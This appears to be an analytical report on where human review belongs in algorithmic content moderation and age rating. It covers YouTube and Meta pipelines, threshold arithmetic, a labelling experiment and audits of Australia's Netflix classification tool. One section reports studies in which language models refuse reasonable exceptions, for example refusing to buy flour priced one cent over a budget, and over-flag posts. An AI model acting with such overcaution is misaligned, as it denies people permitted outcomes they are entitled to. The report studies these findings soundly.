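# Where human review should remain in algorithmic decisions about value-laden content

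## What an algorithm decides about content, and where people come in

Content moderation means deciding whether material may stay on an online service, and with what limits. On the largest services, software does most of this work because there are too few people to do it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook carried about 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. Software known as a recommender system also chooses and orders what each user sees from the material that stays up. Broadcasters, regulators and schools use similar tools to judge what suits children.

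Human review here means that a person examines an individual item or decision and can change the outcome. It is much narrower than human control. A platform's executives would still decide what it allows if it abolished human review, and even a large staff of reviewers may have no say in the policy they apply. "Human in the loop" is a looser term that covers any arrangement in which an automated decision needs or allows a person's intervention, so a company can truthfully use it for very different practices.

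### One video, from policy to audit

Suppose a midwife uploads a six-minute video that teaches new mothers to breastfeed, with a bare breast visible for most of it. Northeastern University's teaching guide *Content Moderation Techniques* uses photographs of breastfeeding to show how much users disagree. Some see nudity akin to pornography, while others see something natural and worth celebrating.

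Long before the upload, a small number of people wrote a policy on nudity. YouTube described its process in *On policy development at YouTube* (2022). Staff watch dozens or hundreds of videos, draft several versions of a policy, and list which videos each version would remove, restrict by age or leave alone. A group of executives reviews the preferred draft, and the company's top leaders, including the chief executive, give final approval. The policy has to balance serious harm against free expression, and thousands of moderators have to be able to apply it consistently.

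Other people then turn the policy into labelled examples. YouTube asks its most experienced moderators to use the draft guidelines to sort violating videos from the rest. It then widens the test to hundreds of moderators and rewrites the guidelines until the larger group is accurate too. The results help to train the software. "Accurate" here presumably means matching what the policy's writers intended, since it is hard to see what other standard could apply. Labellers have to interpret the policy, and they may label a video differently if asked what it shows rather than whether it breaks a rule.

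When the midwife uploads her video, a classifier scores it. A classifier is a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as "breaks the nudity rule". Say the score is 0.3, which means that about three in ten videos with that score break the rule. The system compares the score with a threshold and acts if the score is higher. A person chose the threshold, but nobody looks at the video during these steps. According to the help page *How YouTube reviews content*, YouTube lets its systems act alone only when their confidence is high, and in most cases a trained reviewer sees the video before YouTube acts on it.

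If the video stays up, the recommender ranks it. People shape the ranking by choosing its objective, which is the quantity the system is built to maximise, and the weights within that objective. They do not check the order in which each viewer sees videos. Ranking is also a milder form of moderation. YouTube explains in its enforcement FAQ that a video its reviewers find borderline can stay online behind a warning but lose its comments and its place among suggested videos.

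Reviewers cannot see everything, so platforms have to decide what they see first. Meta (2024) says it prioritises content for review by severity, how fast a post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers mostly add context. YouTube's example is a Hitler speech from the Nuremberg rallies, which may break its hate speech policy when it stands alone but would probably be acceptable in a documentary that condemns the Nazis. The reviewer's verdict then becomes training data. Because the software picks the items that people see, it gets no corrections on the items it did not pick, a problem Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling.

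The midwife can appeal if her video is removed, and on YouTube a person reviews the appeal. She can supply facts that the classifier didn't have. Meta set up the Oversight Board to rule on hard cases, and the Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for this opportunity so that people can point out satire or condemnation that a human or automated moderator has misread. Between July and September 2022, YouTube removed more than 5.6 million videos, received roughly 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos. The overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that the platform reverses, was about 11%. That rate is weak evidence about the other 95% of removals, which nobody challenged. Some of those uploaders knew they had broken a rule, and others may have given up.

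Platforms also audit because of that gap. They need separate samples to measure missed violations (false negatives), where an item that broke the rules stayed up, and wrongful removals (false positives), where the platform acted against an item that broke none. To measure missed violations, YouTube samples views and has people judge the videos. It estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the same quarter of 2022 were of violating material. For wrongful removals, Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes sampling content that Meta has already acted against. Two people may label an item, and a third breaks any tie. By this measure, about 91% of actions on Facebook were correct in mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

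Auditors also rely on human judgement. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new training and workflows that changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

Companies can add or remove people at each stage separately. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a plan in which AI takes over more of the item-by-item enforcement, reducing human review. Staff continue to write policy, evaluate the models and make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account.

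### Rules, standards and what software can apply

Whether the midwife's video shows a bare breast is a factual question, one about what an item contains. Whether a service should allow it is a normative choice, a choice about what ought to be allowed, shown or preferred, and data alone cannot settle it. A policy joins the two, and can do so through a rule or a standard. A rule names the facts that trigger it, such as "shows a bare breast". A standard, such as "sexually gratuitous" or "age-appropriate", requires judgement when the case arrives.

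*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, applies the distinction between rules and standards to automation in American government agencies, which had begun to let software cut off welfare benefits and put names on no-fly lists. In her example, a speed limit of fifty miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the circumstances is a standard. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, and they leave less room for favouritism. Standards let the decision fit the case and can force the person deciding to give reasons. Citron argued that software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen, knowingly or not, to govern by rules. She considered automation a good choice where consistency matters more than discretion, but thought people should make the decisions that call for a standard.

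She also worried that agencies might come to prefer rules even where a standard would give better results, because rules are so much cheaper to automate. Similarly, YouTube requires thousands of moderators to apply a policy identically, which favours policies with clear triggers even before any machine is involved.

One objection is that applying a rule takes judgement too. Citron partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that police officers use their own judgement about who has broken the speed limit. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues that Robohub covered from the We Robot conference, tested the point by asking 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, one of the plainest rules in law. According to a passage quoted by Slashdot, the programmers still had to decide whether a long run of readings above the limit was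 one offence or many. The statute left this open. A content rule such as "shows a bare breast" also leaves open whether a single frame or an oil painting counts.

This objection weakens the simple version of Citron's distinction more than it weakens her argument. When an agency automates a rule, judgement moves from the officer at the roadside to the programmer, who exercises it once for everybody, usually out of sight. Citron had complained of this. For example, Colorado's benefits software asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars, and it imposed unlawful income limits on breast cancer patients.

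Her technical premise, that software can only apply rules, no longer holds. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, can apply a written standard to a case that nobody anticipated. *Silicon Formalism*, a paper quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, compared human judges with a GPT model. The model followed the law as consistently under a standard as under a rule. The judges did somewhat better under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. But consistency was never the main reason to use a standard. If a policy requires content to be "age-appropriate" and its writers have not settled what that means, a model will apply the same interpretation a million times, and it is unclear whose view of childhood that interpretation reflects.

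### The value choice inside a threshold

Thresholds look like engineering, and in part they are. The usual derivation goes back to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the probability that a video breaks the rule, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful removal and C_missed the cost of a missed violation. Removing the video has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because it is a mistake only if the video was innocent. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Removal is the cheaper option when

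p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

If a missed harmful video counts as nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold for removal is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If a wrongful removal counts as nine times as bad instead, the threshold is 0.9. The midwife's video, which scored 0.3, comes down under the first threshold and stays up under the second, though the classifier is equally good in both cases. Under the first, the platform removes her video even though it estimates that she probably broke no rule. This can be rational, as in Elkan's example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

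The probability p comes from the data, but people must decide how bad each kind of mistake is, in money or any other unit. Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that the method usually takes these values as given. Leaving them out is still a choice, because an ordinary classifier uses a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. By the same formula, a platform that removes content only when p is above 0.9 is behaving as though a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a miss. When Meta raised the confidence its filters needed in January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the change a "tradeoff" and said that the company would "catch less bad stuff".

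Even p is not purely factual. It is an estimate of how often people applying the policy would call such a video a violation, so it depends on the policy and the labels.

### When a reviewer is worth the cost

The same arithmetic can be used to decide when to bring in a person. A wrongful removal still counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, and the midwife's video has p = 0.3. Removing the video automatically has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so a system without reviewers removes it. With a reviewer who errs 10% of the time in each direction, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 for harmless videos plus 0.3 × 0.1 × 9 for harmful ones, or 0.34 in total. Review is therefore worthwhile if the wages, the delay, and the toll on reviewers together add less than 0.7 − 0.34 = 0.36 in the same units.

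At other scores the answer changes. For a video at p = 0.6, automatic removal has an expected loss of 0.4 and the reviewer one of 0.58, so review makes matters worse even if it is free. The reviewer wrongly clears one harmful video in ten, and at these costs that outweighs the innocent videos saved. With this reviewer and these costs, review can help only between scores of about 0.01 and 0.5. Reverse the costs and the useful band runs from 0.5 to about 0.99. The midwife's video then falls outside it: leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.3, and sending it to the reviewer raises that to 0.66. So the value judgement that sets the threshold also determines where human review is any use. (A reviewer who took the score into account would do better than this one, who ignores it.)

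Platforms commonly use a band of this kind, removing posts that score above an upper threshold, keeping those that score below a lower one, and sending the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng find two faults with fixed bands. First, an average score can hide a wide spread, so a category whose posts vary widely may deserve review more than a borderline category whose posts are all alike. Second, fixed bands ignore the queue, where reviewing one post keeps others waiting. Their alternative sends a post to review only when the expected loss from relying on the software exceeds the delay that the post would impose on the rest. However, their model assumes that reviewers judge a post's harm without error, and the example above shows how much depends on that assumption.

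### Why suitability for children is harder

All of this assumes a single policy and a single weighting of the two kinds of error, and suitability for children has neither. An age rating, a label stating the ages a work is judged suitable for, has to cover both six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds, and children of the same age also differ. Two labellers who disagree about whether the midwife's video shows a breast can replay it, but if they disagree about whether a ten-year-old should see it, neither is necessarily mistaken, and it is unclear what p is the probability of.

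The harms are also hard to weigh, because both errors can hurt the child. Frightening or sexual material can do harm, and so can over-restriction, which is easier to overlook because nobody notices when a teenager fails to find a video. YouTube can age-restrict a video that breaks none of its rules, which makes it unavailable to anyone who is under 18 or logged out. If that happened to the midwife's video, a sixteen-year-old mother would lose access to it, even though she is among the people who need it most.

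Families and cultures weigh these harms differently. One parent may think exposure is nine times as bad as needless restriction, and another may think the reverse. If a video scores 0.3, then under the formula the first parent should block it and the second should allow it, and both have reasoned correctly. A platform that applies a single threshold to both households sides with one of them, and a more accurate classifier would not settle which one it should side with.

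## An experiment on judging facts and judging rule violations

People can produce the labels a classifier learns from in two ways. A school that wants software to screen its lunches could ask people whether each meal breaks the school's policy, or it could ask them only what is on the tray and let a line of code work out whether that breaks the policy. The second way looks more objective. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two ways give different answers, although logically they should give the same one.

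The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code named three features, and an item with any one of them broke the code. A meal failed if it was high in sugar, included a significant amount of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. They avoided features that depend on someone's intentions, and phrases such as "sexually provocative", so the codes were much closer to rules than to standards. Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments.

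The labellers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group said whether each of the three features was present and never saw the code. If a worker ticked any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

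The labels from people who only described the items indicated more violations. The average absolute difference between the groups in the share of labellers finding a violation on an item was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. Most of this difference was in one direction, with the describers' average higher by up to 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. Among contentious items, where at least 20% of the describers' labels disagreed with the rest, the highest figure was 63%, also for meals.

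These shares would probably be lower in an ordinary canteen. The researchers picked items that could arguably have at least one of the features, so clear-cut cases were less common than in real life.

### One school meal under both questions

In an invented example, twenty people describe a tray with breaded chicken, a small salad and a flavoured yoghurt. Six tick high sugar, nine tick a significant amount of fried food, and eight tick too little fruit and vegetables. No feature gets a majority, but the ticks come from different people, so 13 of the 20 tick at least one. The code therefore records a violation for 65% of the describers.

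Twenty other people read the policy and decide whether the meal breaks it. They see the same breading and small salad, but only nine of them, or 45%, call it a violation. A system that follows the majority bans the meal if it is trained on the first group's judgments and allows it if it is trained on the second group's.

The four-person gap in the invented example matches the average for meals, but it would not be statistically significant for a single item. With 20 people in each group and opinion this divided, the gap would have to be about seven people to be significant. So the 37.8% of meals that did show a significant difference mostly had gaps much wider than four.

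Some of the harshness may arise because one wrong tick among three features is enough to fail a meal. If people wrongly tick each feature 10% of the time, and independently, a harmless meal fails 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the time. This can't explain all of the harshness, because the describers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the other group did. The other group may have ticked fewer features because it did so only after giving a verdict. However, Balagopalan and colleagues found in a smaller check that asking for the features first did not significantly change the verdicts.

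### Context and the benefit of the doubt

The two groups may have differed only because the people who read the policy knew more. What counts as "high sugar content" is different at a birthday party than at school, so someone describing a meal without the policy might apply the wrong standard. To test this, the researchers asked a third group the same questions about features but also told them the purpose, which for meals was to identify food that was "healthy and wholesome".

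If missing context had caused the gap, this group's labels should have been closer to those of the people judging violations. They still differed significantly in all four settings. For meals and pets, they did not differ significantly from the labels of the describers who had no context. For comments, adding context raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. A phrase about wholesomeness gives people less information than a full policy, so the test does not fully rule out this explanation, but it makes it hard to believe that giving describers more context would close the gap.

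Balagopalan and colleagues suggest instead that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong verdict may hurt somebody while a wrong description is only a factual mistake. If both mistakes seem equally bad, the threshold formula gives 0.5, so a person who is 60% sure that a meal is too sugary will tick the box. If a wrongful ban seems three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.75 and the same person lets the meal through. The experiment did not measure how bad the participants thought each mistake was, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

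If this is right, the formula is harder to use, because the labels already contain a weighting of the two errors that the labellers chose and nobody wrote down. A platform that trains on those labels and then sets a high threshold to protect its users would count the same concern twice.

### What the trained models learned

The second half of the study trained the same kinds of model on each set of labels, then tested them on new items against the judgments of people who had read the code. Models trained on descriptions were less accurate and more often found violations where those people had found none. The average drop in accuracy was as large as the drop from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

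For comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by about 2%. Keeping the small model and training it on verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, although results in this setting varied a lot between models. Here the wording of the question given to labellers mattered more than the choice of model, which engineers put great effort into.

It is less clear how many real systems contain this mistake, because companies rarely disclose how they label their data. Balagopalan and colleagues point to software that checks clothing on construction sites and software that supervises online exams. The finding applies less to YouTube, whose moderators already judge whether videos break the rules.

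### Two readings of the result

The study can support a case for keeping people in the decision itself. Balagopalan and colleagues call normative judgement a holistic process that does not divide neatly into predicting facts and applying a rule. If they are right, a machine that derives verdicts from facts will keep missing part of that judgement, so a person should decide.

But the result can also be read as a labelling error with a known remedy. Models trained on verdicts predicted verdicts on new items better, as one would expect if the skill can be learned from examples. The experiment did not compare a model with a human reviewer, so it cannot show that a machine is unable to predict what people would decide. On that narrower question, this reading fits the evidence better. Both readings support collecting human judgements of violations, or at the very least testing a system against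 them.

The study treats the crowd's verdict as the right answer, but a dietitian might think the describers were right about the sugar and the judges were too lenient. A school could also reasonably want its policy applied as strictly as the describers' answers imply. More labels from the same crowd would not help the school choose between the describers' answers and the judges'.

### Whose judgement the model predicts

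A majority label also hides the views of labellers who disagreed with it. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much this inflates a classifier's score. They estimated how consistent each labeller was, to separate real opinions from slips, and then compared the classifier's predictions with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority's. They scored a toxic-comment classifier by the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, because the majority labels had left out most of the people who disagreed with the classifier.

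Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed making the choice of labellers explicit. Their system learned to predict how each individual labeller would rate a comment. Its operator specified the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women drawn equally from four ethnic groups. The system sampled labellers who matched, predicted their ratings, combined them, and repeated this with new samples. It could also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

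Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for the toxicity task. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors implicit in a large existing dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. This changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but the 14% figure doesn't establish which jury is right. Because the jurors are predictions, they also can't be persuaded by argument.

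Both projects date from when classifiers generally needed many labelled examples to apply a policy. An LLM can start from the policy's text, but the question of whose labels to use partly remains, because people still have to judge whether the model applied the policy correctly, and the model has to settle whatever the text leaves open. Asking an LLM to represent several views has had mixed results. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Gap* that models could produce a range of judgements on hate speech and offensive language from instructions alone, but often missed the full spread of human opinion when given a few examples to follow.

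### Written policies and literal readings

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models the written policy of Bluesky, a social network, and compared them with Bluesky's deployed moderation system. On 1,000 random posts, the best model scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system scored 0.22 on a measure that combines the share of flags that were right with the share of violations found. The model found about two thirds of the violations, but 45% of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's system flagged nothing wrongly but found only 12% of the violations. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the human labellers judged just 27 of the posts to be violations.

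When the models received only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far more posts than people did. Detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the flagging and brought the better open models closer to human rates. As with the school meals, a system given only a list of forbidden features is harsh, and people are more lenient largely because they know when those features don't count.

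A model might still read the full text more literally than its writers would. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared how 303 people and 13 LLMs responded to ten everyday scenarios. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of people bought it, while the models almost always refused. In another, 79% of people approved welfare benefits for a family one dollar over the income limit. Asking the models to reason within an ethical framework barely helped. One response from OpenAI's GPT-4o included the argument that overspending by a cent might damage the friend's trust.

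Training on human judgements helped much more. After GPT-4o had learned from 50 people's explanations in a scenario, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 42.6 to 15.9 points. With yes-or-no answers alone, the gap fell to 29.3 points. But for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than explanations.

Legal experiments have found similar strictness. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model responded to precedent but not to sympathy, whereas professional judges had done the opposite. This could be an advantage in content moderation, where a likeable uploader should not be treated more leniently.

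The best evidence against simple literalism comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025; revised in August 2026 to include newer models). The study used cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose conflict. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. People and models both gave weight to wording and purpose when they rated whether someone had broken the rule. In a round with four newer models, the median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91. The pattern also held for cases written after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain it. In the original cases, though, wording had a larger effect on all four of the older models than on people.

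The disagreement between these studies probably has more to do with their questions than with better models, since both tested GPT-4o. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, and DiSorbo and colleagues asked what to do about it. A person can agree that $10.01 is over the limit and still buy the flour. A model may therefore recognise violations almost as people do but be much stricter about acting on them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) similarly finds that LLMs expect people to punish and intervene over broken social norms more than people do, when the usual human response is to do nothing. A platform that lets a model remove posts needs both judgements, and testing whether the model recognises violations provides little evidence of how well it decides what to do about them.

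Models also vary less than people do. In a study by Choi that *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites, three models' answers to legal questions differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points. *Generative Gap Filling* calculates from Choi's data that the typical individual differs from that average by 21 to 23 points. By that measure, a model is about as good a guide to the average view as one person picked at random, but a platform using the model would in effect be giving that one person every case.

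The consequences of this show up where people disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones, and found that about one in seven belonged to a case that moderators disputed. They then gave six LLMs each community's rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and about 0.51 on disputed ones, on a balanced test where guessing scores about 0.5. Some of the shortfall may be fixable, because none of the six was among the strongest models of 2026 and they saw the comment without the conversation around it. But the study treated the last moderator's decision as the correct answer in disputed cases, so a better model could learn to predict that decision without resolving the disagreement among moderators.

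## Age ratings by algorithm in Australia

Since December 2016, software built by Netflix has issued official Australian age ratings for films and series on Netflix's service. The law treats each rating as a decision of the Classification Board, the public body that rates films, and the Board can overrule it. The government has twice compared samples of the software's ratings with the Board's and recorded how often the two disagreed and in which direction.

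### How the Board rates a film

Companies must have films classified before selling or distributing them in Australia. G (general), PG (parental guidance) and M (mature, not recommended for under-15s) are only advisory. MA 15+ legally requires under-15s to have a parent or guardian with them, and R 18+ is for adults only. X 18+ covers pornography, and RC means "refused classification".

Board members consider six elements: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. Each rating category limits the impact these elements can have, from very mild at G through mild, moderate and strong to high at R 18+. Impact depends on context, detail and tone, so it is a standard rather than a rule. The Classification Board and Classification Review Board (2025) cite *Mithde*, an Indian romance in which a young man fights five armed intruders. The film got a G because the camera never shows a blow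 landing or puts both fighters in the same shot. A plain list of the film's contents would probably have suggested a higher rating.

The law also requires the Board to consider what "reasonable adults" generally accept and the work's artistic or educational merit. The government must consider whether the Board's members broadly represent the community. In 2024–25 the Board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members. They included a fine art valuer and a former cinema manager, and still took notes by hand.

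This method could not keep up with streaming. Netflix launched in Australia in 2015 and at first sent its original productions to the Board. In a 2020 submission to the government, *Review of Australia's classification regulation*, Netflix argued that no single body could watch so much new material in time for a worldwide release. Netflix had a commercial interest in this claim, but the numbers support it. Its tool made 2,027 decisions in 2018, or about eight every working day, and many of them covered a whole season of a series.

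### From a description to a published rating

The tool starts with data about what a film contains. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) does not specify whether people or software recorded those data. The official definition of a classification tool, in Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool*, allows for either.

Logic rules then turn the description into a rating. In a simplified example, a film has mild coarse language, moderate violence and strong drug use. The language fits within PG and the violence within M, but the drug use requires MA 15+, so the film is rated MA 15+. The rules also produce consumer advice, the short warning next to the rating, such as "Strong drug use". Netflix said in 2020 that its tool had to be able to produce more than 60 warnings, while the Dutch rating system used six.

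The tool sends its decision to the department's database, which automatically posts it on a public website, and Netflix displays it to subscribers. Nobody on the Board has to approve it first. The Board can check it later, for example after a complaint, press coverage or a request from the minister or Netflix. If the Board would have chosen a different rating, or considers the advice misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate, it can revoke the decision and must then replace it with its own.

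Citron's distinction between rules and standards separates two steps in this process. Assigning MA 15+ to "strong drug use" follows a rule, which software can apply perfectly. Deciding that a scene is "strong" rather than "moderate" means applying a standard, which takes judgement. A person or software makes that decision when describing the film, and the public knows least about this step.

### Two audits of the Netflix tool

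The pilot ran from December 2016 to May 2018. In the first phase, Netflix kept adjusting the tool's logic, and the department audited 119 titles, choosing 82 of them to test the changes. In the second phase, the department drew 127 titles at random from the 473 that the tool had rated in November and December 2017. Trained assessors watched them and recommended ratings, and the Board made the final decisions. The tool matched the Board on 117 titles, was one level stricter on five and one level more lenient on five.

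The minister approved the tool for ongoing use in October 2018. The department then audited that year's decisions, as Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) describes. The Board watched 66 titles picked at random and 11 more that had prompted a complaint, press coverage or a query. Of the random titles, the tool's rating matched the Board's for 49, was one level too strict for 13 and was one level too lenient for four.

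The department and Netflix had agreed to call a decision "broadly consistent" if the rating matched the Board's, or was one level higher in a borderline case. The consumer advice also had to come from an agreed list and describe something actually in the film.

| What counts as a success | Pilot (127 titles) | 2018 decisions (66 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating or one level higher | 96% | 94% |
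| "Broadly consistent", including the advice | 93% | 89% |
| Same rating or one level lower | 96% | 80% |
| Same rating only | 92% | 74% |

The department suggested that the smaller sample might explain the fall from 93% to 89%, and a change of that size could easily be chance. The fall in exact matches from 92% to 74% is harder to explain that way. If the tool's true rate of agreement had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear only about one time in a thousand. The official measure barely reflected this fall because most of the new disagreements were ratings that were too strict.

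One possible cause is that the Board changed how it checked. In the pilot, it had the assessors' reports and could choose to watch a film. In the later audit, it watched every title, so it may have noticed more of the context that softens a scene. The tool or the mix of titles could also have changed.

### What the 94% leaves out

Australian Classification's *Australia leading the way with Netflix on classification* led with the most flattering figure, that the tool gave the same rating or one higher in 94% of the titles assessed. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of titles, but because the sample was small, the true rate of exact matches for 2018 could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 83%.

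The department treated the two errors differently because it considered that a rating below the Board's would not protect consumers adequately, and a parent who relies on the label might well agree. But the 94% figure includes no penalty for a rating one level too high. If a wrongful restriction carries no penalty, the threshold formula gives a threshold of zero, and a tool could choose the stricter rating whenever it was in doubt without being penalised.

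The requirement that a case be borderline was meant to prevent this, but it seems to have had little effect. Across the two audits, the department accepted 17 of the 18 ratings that were too strict. It rejected the other because the tool had warned of violence in a film that contained none.

Ratings that are too strict can also do harm. The tool rated a season of *David Attenborough's Natural Curiosities* PG for "predatory animal behaviour", and the Board changed it to G. Netflix uses ratings, along with human curators, to filter what appears on children's profiles, so an error like this could hide a nature documentary from a child. Three of the 13 overly strict ratings in the 2018 sample were MA 15+ where the Board chose M, which turns advice into a legal restriction. Someone mainly worried about over-restriction could count the lenient errors as successes instead, and would report a success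 rate of 80%.

The lenient errors matter too. In three of the four, the tool rated a film M and the Board rated it MA 15+. The audit corrected only the errors in its sample. If 6% of all the tool's decisions in 2018 were too lenient, that would be about 120 titles, though the sample is compatible with anything from about 50 to 300.

### The Board as a yardstick

The Board revoked 53 of the 66 random decisions, 36 of them only because of the consumer advice. So it replaced 80% of a sample in which the department considered 89% of decisions broadly consistent. Some of the changes were substantial, but others were trivial. The tool gave the same advice, "Violence Mature Themes", to two M-rated films, *Papa the Great* and *Dukhtar*. The Board preferred "Mature themes and violence" for both, yet it revoked only the decision on *Dukhtar*.

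The Board was therefore inconsistent about wording, and it may also be inconsistent about ratings. Its members sometimes split, and a separate Review Board can reach a different decision. Neither audit had two panels rate the same films independently, so it is unclear how good 74% agreement is. The tool would be nearly as reliable as a second panel if two panels agreed on 80% of titles, but much less reliable if they agreed on 98%. The department also did not report hiding the tool's ratings from the Board, so they may have influenced its members.

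Both audits measured agreement with the Board, which is only a proxy for what Australians consider suitable. The department received only two complaints about the tool's decisions during the pilot, but few viewers are likely to write to a government department about a rating. The audits also could not test whether the tool would refuse to classify extreme material, because Netflix said it did not carry any.

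Parliament has since tried to reduce revocations over minor differences in the wording of advice, through a reform that took effect in March 2024. Netflix complained in its *Modernising Australia's Classification Scheme* that the Board was still recommending changes such as replacing "Coarse language, nudity" with "Coarse language and nudity".

### Four tools and a small board

Australia now has four approved tools, including Amazon's, which was approved in September 2024 and rates titles on Prime Video. Spherex's tool rates films for client companies, and the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of ratings bodies, has one for mobile and online games. Before approving a tool, the minister must consider whether its ratings match the Board's, whether it can refuse classification, whether it can adapt when the scheme changes, and whether it reports its decisions to the public database.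 The minister can attach conditions to an approval and withdraw it if the tool breaches them.

Companies can also use accredited classifiers, people who have taken the government's training and passed an exam. The Classification Board and Classification Review Board reported these figures for 2024–25:

| Who or what decided | Decisions | Checked closely | Revoked over the rating | Revoked over advice only |
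|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix tool | 2,237 | 46 | 10 | 22 |
| Spherex tool | 1,110 | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Amazon tool | 3,907 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| IARC tool | 394,619 | 4,621 | 2,192 | 1,649 |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 27 | 22 |

The Board changed the rating in 34% of the human decisions it checked and in 22% of those by the three film tools. These are not error rates, because the Board looks closely at decisions it already suspects. It may also have chosen the human decisions differently from the tools' decisions, so the figures do not show that the tools are better than trained people, but they give no reason to assume that the tools are worse.

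It is also unclear whether checking suspect titles finds more mistakes than checking random ones. In the 2018 audit, three of the 11 targeted titles (27%) had the wrong rating, compared with 26% of the random ones. Eleven titles are too few to tell, but regular random samples would show how often the tools are wrong and whether the targeting works. Netflix says a review covering the second half of 2023 found only one assessed title that was not broadly consistent, but does not say how many titles the Board assessed.

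The Board itself made 829 of the roughly 406,000 decisions in 2024–25. It still rates most of the biggest films, including more than 80% of the 20 biggest cinema releases of 2025 (Classification Board, 2026). Without industry ratings, much of the remaining material would realistically have had no rating, since the Board says the 2024 reforms brought in a large amount of material that had been outside the system.

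The regulator and the company divided the work of rating HBO Max's catalogue differently in Australia and Britain. For the Australian launch, accredited classifiers working for Warner Brothers Discovery rated 1,603 titles, and the company reused broadcasters' ratings for others. For the British launch in March 2026, the BBFC, Britain's film ratings body, used its own AI tool to help classify the whole catalogue.

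### Games that developers describe themselves

To use the IARC tool, a developer fills in a questionnaire about a game's content. The tool turns the answers into a separate rating for each participating country, based on that country's standards. The obvious weakness is that the developer, who describes the game, may want a lower rating.

Government staff and the Board checked about 1.2% of the tool's Australian decisions in 2024–25, concentrating on risks such as shooting games, gore and simulated gambling. They revoked 83% of the decisions they checked, and raised ratings about six times as often as they lowered them. Developers may be understating what their games contain, but checkers who look for risky content would find more ratings that are too low even if developers were accurate. With the Netflix tool, the Board lowered eight ratings and raised two.

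Games also show how quickly software can apply a new rule. In September 2024 the government set a minimum rating of M for games that sell random rewards, such as loot boxes, and made simulated gambling R 18+. The tool's R 18+ ratings rose from 1,944 to 7,501 in a year, and the new rule is the most likely explanation. The government had to decide only once how seriously to treat gambling, but the software relies on developers to disclose these features.

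### Changing the standard

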